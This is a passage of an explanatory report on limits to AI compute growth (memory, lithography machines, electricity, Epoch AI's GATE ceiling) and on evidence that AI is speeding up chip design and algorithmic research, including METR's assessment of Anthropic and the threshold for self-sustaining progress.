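Nvidia appears to expect a long shortage too. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Such contracts encourage memory makers to build factories, but they leave less memory for other buyers until those factories are running.

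### Factories and lithography machines

Dylan Patel expects the main bottleneck after memory to be the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them in volume. It can build about 70 a year and will reach only just over 100 by 2030, because its suppliers make parts such as mirrors in small numbers with very specialised staff.

The 700 or so ultraviolet machines that should exist by 2030 could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made nothing but AI chips. A data centre that draws one gigawatt needs about 55,000 of TSMC's most advanced wafers for its Rubin chips, Nvidia's latest generation. Each wafer goes through an ultraviolet machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the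 time, so it manages about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore takes about 3.5 machines working for a year.

Those 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only 2.4% more. The machines raise chip prices much more by limiting supply, which makes customers bid more, than by adding to the cost of making each chip. Patel's firm sells forecasts of this kind, and his simple version ignores improvements in the machines' speed.

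Dwarkesh Patel estimates that computing capacity at AI companies grows about threefold a year, which he gets by multiplying 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from wafers that used to go into phones and other devices. The last factor can't continue, because AI already takes 60% of TSMC's most advanced wafers, and taking all of them would multiply the supply by only 1.67. After that, capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year unless companies built factories faster.

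Transistors themselves may also stop getting cheaper. Dylan Patel says that lithography has gone from 17% of the cost of an advanced wafer around 2014 to about 30%. If the other steps had stayed the same price, this would have made a wafer 19% more expensive. Manufacturers used to make up for such increases by fitting far more transistors on each wafer. But Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a 2022 engineering roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by that ratio in both directions, a wafer would hold 1.6 times as many, compared with about 180 times as many if the number doubled every two years over the same 15 years. Each transistor would then become more expensive if the cost of a wafer rose by more than 60%.

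### Electricity

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price. If chips became ten times cheaper with the same speed and power use, electricity would cost as much as the chip. Further price cuts would then help less and less, and compute per dollar could keep growing only if chips used less energy per calculation or electricity got cheaper.

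Data centres have also had to wait for enough electricity to reach their sites. Dylan Patel expects power to be less of a constraint within a few years, because companies can install gas turbines on site and finish a data centre in under a year, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Forecasts of the power needed vary widely. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, while S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that GPU servers will require just over 60 gigawatts more worldwide by the end of 2030.

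### GATE's ceiling

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, puts the highest achievable compute per dollar at 10²³ FLOP per year, 100,000 times the 10¹⁸ of an H100. This limit depends mainly on how little energy a calculation could use.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that energy limit. Chips use energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. For the wires,

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

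The team gave each quantity a range, from the best that physics seems to allow to a modest improvement on today, and then drew thousands of random combinations. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. Energy per multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times what an H100 achieves. The estimate could easily be five times too high or too low. GPUs' energy efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

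*GATE* combines this limit with several other assumptions. Together they account for the whole gain:

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chips cost nothing, so users pay only for ten years of electricity | 5 |
| Electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 10 |
| Energy use falls to the estimated limit, still at 16 bits | 207 |
| 4-bit numbers replace 16-bit ones | 16 |
| All together | About 160,000, which *GATE* rounds down to 100,000 |

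Only the factor of 207 comes from a study of what chips could do. The tenfold fall in electricity prices is an assumption, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note that energy prices have fallen far more slowly than hardware prices. The factor of 16 comes from using 16-bit numbers for the starting point and 4-bit numbers for the ceiling. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can already multiply 4-bit numbers, so buyers already have part of that gain. If electricity prices and the number format stay the same, the ceiling is only about 1,000 times today's level, even assuming chips are free.

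*GATE* notes that other bottlenecks may come first, and allows for a limit anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million times today's level. The limit could also be higher, because the energy study leaves out some unconventional designs. One is reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Another does arithmetic inside the memory to avoid moving the data.

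### The case for a much lower ceiling

Sceptics doubt that chipmakers can get close to these limits, because some of the largest recent gains can't be repeated. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that number formats are already close to their minimum size. Further specialisation would also add little. By Bill Dally's figures, removing all the overhead from a tensor-core instruction would make it only 1.2 times as efficient.

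That leaves better manufacturing. The 2022 roadmap projects that supply voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts by 2037, with no improvement in capacitance per metre. If wires shorten in proportion to gate spacing, the formula above gives a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. With the saving on overhead, the total gain is about 2.1-fold.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach each ceiling at two past rates of growth. The faster rate is Epoch AI's recent 49% a year. The slower is the starting rate in *GATE*, which is close to the rate measured for GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

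| Ceiling | Gain over an H100 | Years at tenfold per 5.8 years | Years at tenfold per 8.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, top of its range | 10 million | 40 | 59 |
| *GATE*, central estimate | 100,000 | 29 | 42 |
| With today's electricity price | 16,000 | 24 | 35 |
| With today's electricity price and number format | 1,000 | 17 | 25 |
| Sceptics' case, to 2037 | 2.1 | 2 | 3 |

Growth in compute per dollar would probably slow before any of these ceilings was reached. In *GATE*, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a log scale, so it halves once compute per dollar has grown about 300-fold. If nothing else changed the rate, that 300-fold growth would take 29 years, instead of 21 at a constant rate.

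The sceptics' figure is too low as a forecast of useful calculation per dollar because it covers only energy per operation. Chips can also improve by spending less time waiting for data. Dylan Patel says that Blackwell chips run some large 8-bit models about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation when each user receives 100 tokens a second, although both are made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Much of that gain comes from faster links between chips. The 20-fold figure applies to one kind of work, and the gain per dollar is smaller because Blackwell systems cost more.

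The thousandfold ceiling has better support than the 100,000-fold one because it doesn't depend on cheaper electricity or shorter number formats. But reaching it would take much lower voltages, much shorter wires or far fewer transistors switching per operation, and the roadmap to 2037 includes only small reductions in voltage and wire length.

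## Are AI systems now speeding up work on chips and algorithms?

AI systems are speeding up work on algorithms. A review published in November 2026 found that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because its staff use AI. The published gains in chip design are much smaller. Progress would feed on itself only if better AI sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The most detailed public calculation suggests that the effect is not yet that strong, but several of its inputs are little better than guesses.

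### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for such feedback in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He started from Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law. In those data, research effort rose 18-fold (4.2 doublings) while computing improved roughly a millionfold (20 doublings), or almost five doublings of computing for each doubling of effort.

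People usually cite these data to show that ideas are getting harder to find. Shulman pointed out that this would hardly matter if AI did the research. Doubling the available computing power would allow twice as many AI researchers to run, but keeping the next doubling on schedule takes only about 15% more research effort. The additional effort beyond that would make the doubling arrive sooner.

Suppose the first doubling takes two years and the speed of progress is proportional to effort. With a fixed staff, the next doubling takes 2^(1 ÷ 4.8), or 1.16, times as long, because ideas have become harder to find. If effort also doubles with each doubling, the next one takes only 0.58 times as long, or 14 months, the one after that takes 8 months, and the following one takes less than 5. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into five years, so in practice something else would have to limit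 progress first.

The argument assumes that AI can replace researchers, not just help them with parts of their work. Shulman thought the feedback would become important well before AI could do everything a person can. He suggested watching for when AI raised researchers' productivity by 50–100%, which might cut the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency from eight months to four.

It also assumes that researchers are the only scarce input. The 18-fold rise in effort included spending on laboratories and equipment, and a company doesn't get more of either by copying its engineers in software. Shulman accepted that such inputs could become bottlenecks.

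### Why better software spreads faster than better chips

Shulman expected the feedback to come mainly from software, because a better algorithm can run on chips that companies already own. A better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards.

Suppose AI researchers find an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a task, and a chip design that does twice as much with the same silicon. As soon as developers adopt the algorithm, every suitable chip can do twice as much of that task. The new chip first has to be tested and manufactured. Even Google's first TPU, an unusually quick project, took about 15 months from the start of design to use.

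Once production starts, the delay is fairly short because the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If every new chip used the better design, capacity after a year would be 1 + 2 × 2.3, or 5.6 times the starting level, instead of 3.3 times. That is a 70% gain, compared with the immediate 100% gain from the algorithm.

Better designs also can't replace better factories. Shulman imagined AI doing the work of a million chip designers instead of Nvidia's roughly ten thousand. The AI designers would quickly find most of the improvements possible with existing manufacturing methods, but TSMC would still have to make the chips.

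### Chip layouts and faster code

The best-known use of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put large blocks of circuitry, such as memories. It places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score based on wire length and crowding. In 2021, its developers reported in *Nature* that it could take under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs.

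Critics doubted that AlphaChip beat older software. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, usually did as well or better. Google replied that the team had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips and had given it much less compute. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it is useful, but layout is only one step in chip design, so even a clear advantage there would be little evidence that the whole process is faster.

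AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut a language model's training time by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu note. This implies that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a GPU version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

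A saving of 1% is worth a lot to a company with Google's computing bill, but it is small compared with the usual rate of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises 1% about every three days. The speedup from using a chip more fully is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already running at 50% of a chip's peak can at most double in speed.

### How much faster do people work?

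Most AI research still involves people who use AI as an assistant, and it is hard to measure how much it helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) judged that AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026, but called its new data very weak evidence. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and its records of working time were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

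Surveys give much larger numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the staff were answering and how long they spent on it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing.

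People who correctly estimate how much AI speeds up their work can still misjudge how much value it adds, because they may use it for quick extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey of technical workers.

Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they have the same problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates from this that researchers' total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

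### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure progress itself instead of asking people how productive they felt. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview about 15 staff.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The result depends partly on unreleased models, since an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

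Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged overall that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mainly by assisting staff, not by doing research on its own.

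Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR also warned that the data might understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look bigger than it was.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

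A substantial acceleration is likely, because several kinds of evidence pointed the same way and METR had less reason than Anthropic to favour a particular answer. Its exact size is much less certain. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

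### Getting more from each experiment

If compute for experiments limits research, choosing better experiments helps more than programming faster. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training text or training a small language model, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task.

The person or model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 GPU, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

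The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282 each, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, mostly for their pay. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

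But the models' final scores, measured by how far they improved on a simple starting solution, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because small improvements take a lot of compute late in a project, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner without ending up far ahead.

The models mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not reward invention. The models were worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

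Real research also lacks the clear scores these tasks provide. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts could see the scores, so the lower figure is not a fair comparison with people.

If a multiplier of 2.3 held for all of a developer's experiments, it would equal about eight months of growth in computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year. But that extrapolates a long way, from one chip to clusters of thousands. The test also measures how many hours an experimenter needs on a single GPU, and having more GPUs at once is not the same as more time to learn from each result.

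### When would progress feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

**return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

If the product is above 1, algorithmic progress speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of compute. If the product is below 1, progress slows down unless those inputs keep growing.

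Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental compute of leading developers. The return to research, which is the ratio of these two growth rates, is therefore about 1, compared with almost 5 for chips. Shulman had expected a higher return for software because in 2023 the field's workforce seemed to be doubling only every several years.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, a 1% increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency does the same. This gives a response of 6.5. The remaining number, the gain in research productivity per point, therefore has to exceed

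1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%.

At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.065 points more capable. This raises research productivity by 1%, which in time produces another 1% gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the upgrade had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper takes the actual gain to be the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, and that models had gained 16 points since then. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so productivity rose about 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6, well short of 1.

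Even below the threshold, feedback more than doubles each gain in efficiency. A 1% gain leads to a further gain of nearly 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on. METR's finding that progress has doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

### The weakest inputs

The productivity figure is the weakest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it covers only the work people do. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If each input matters in proportion to its share of spending, a common assumption in economics, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That works out to 3% per point instead of 9%.

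More recently reported gains are much higher. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. The cube root of 12 is 2.3, close to the doubling that METR found, though the match may be a coincidence.

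The threshold applies to the gain from the latest improvement in AI, not the average gain since 2025. A doubling of productivity between Mythos 5 and the newer model would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. If staff count as only a third of research effort, the difference would have to be less than 1.5 points. Determining whether the gain exceeded the threshold would require the internal model's score and a better measure of productivity.

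The return to research is also uncertain. The next table varies one growth rate at a time and keeps the other numbers fixed. Thresholds are in natural logarithms, as in the original calculation.

| Assumption | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.0 | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year (highest estimate for all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |
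| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year (illustration) | 0.7 | 23% |

Under the tenfold estimate, the 9% gain would already exceed the threshold. The last row matters because companies now spend far more compute on AI assistants for their own researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less.

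The response of 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. That assumption is false when an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the training run.

Later evidence makes the threshold look closer than it did in the paper, mainly because the reported gains grew so fast, but it does not show that anyone has crossed the threshold.

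### Would compute hold it back?

Those who expect self-sustaining acceleration can point out that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. AI is also improving at the parts of research that people expected humans to keep doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

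*TasteVal* strengthens this case because better-chosen experiments make up for a lack of compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend from their results into an existing forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that better experimental judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at large-scale research improves as fast as skill at their small tasks.

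Whitfill and Wu consider whether progress could run away if AI fully replaced human researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute for experiments. If they can, progress can run away when the return to research is above 1, and the estimate of about 1 is at that threshold. If they can't, the extra researchers soon have too few experiments to work with, and progress can run away only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of humans could have produced runaway progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, but their data fit both the case where researchers can make up for a lack of compute and the case where they can't.

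AI could also speed up progress, but only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training would still need the other half, so efficiency could at most double. AI is likely to help most where results are quick to check, such as faster GPU code, and less with new network designs that researchers have to test at large scale.

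Over a longer period, better AI can also bring in revenue that companies spend on more chips, which make further improvements in AI possible. Epoch AI's *GATE* model includes this feedback but adds costs for expanding production quickly, so each extra dollar buys less when everyone tries to build at once. The current shortages of memory and factory capacity have the same effect. Chip designs and algorithms may improve faster with AI's help, but until AI also speeds up the building of factories and lithography machines, the pace of that building will determine how fast the number of chips grows.
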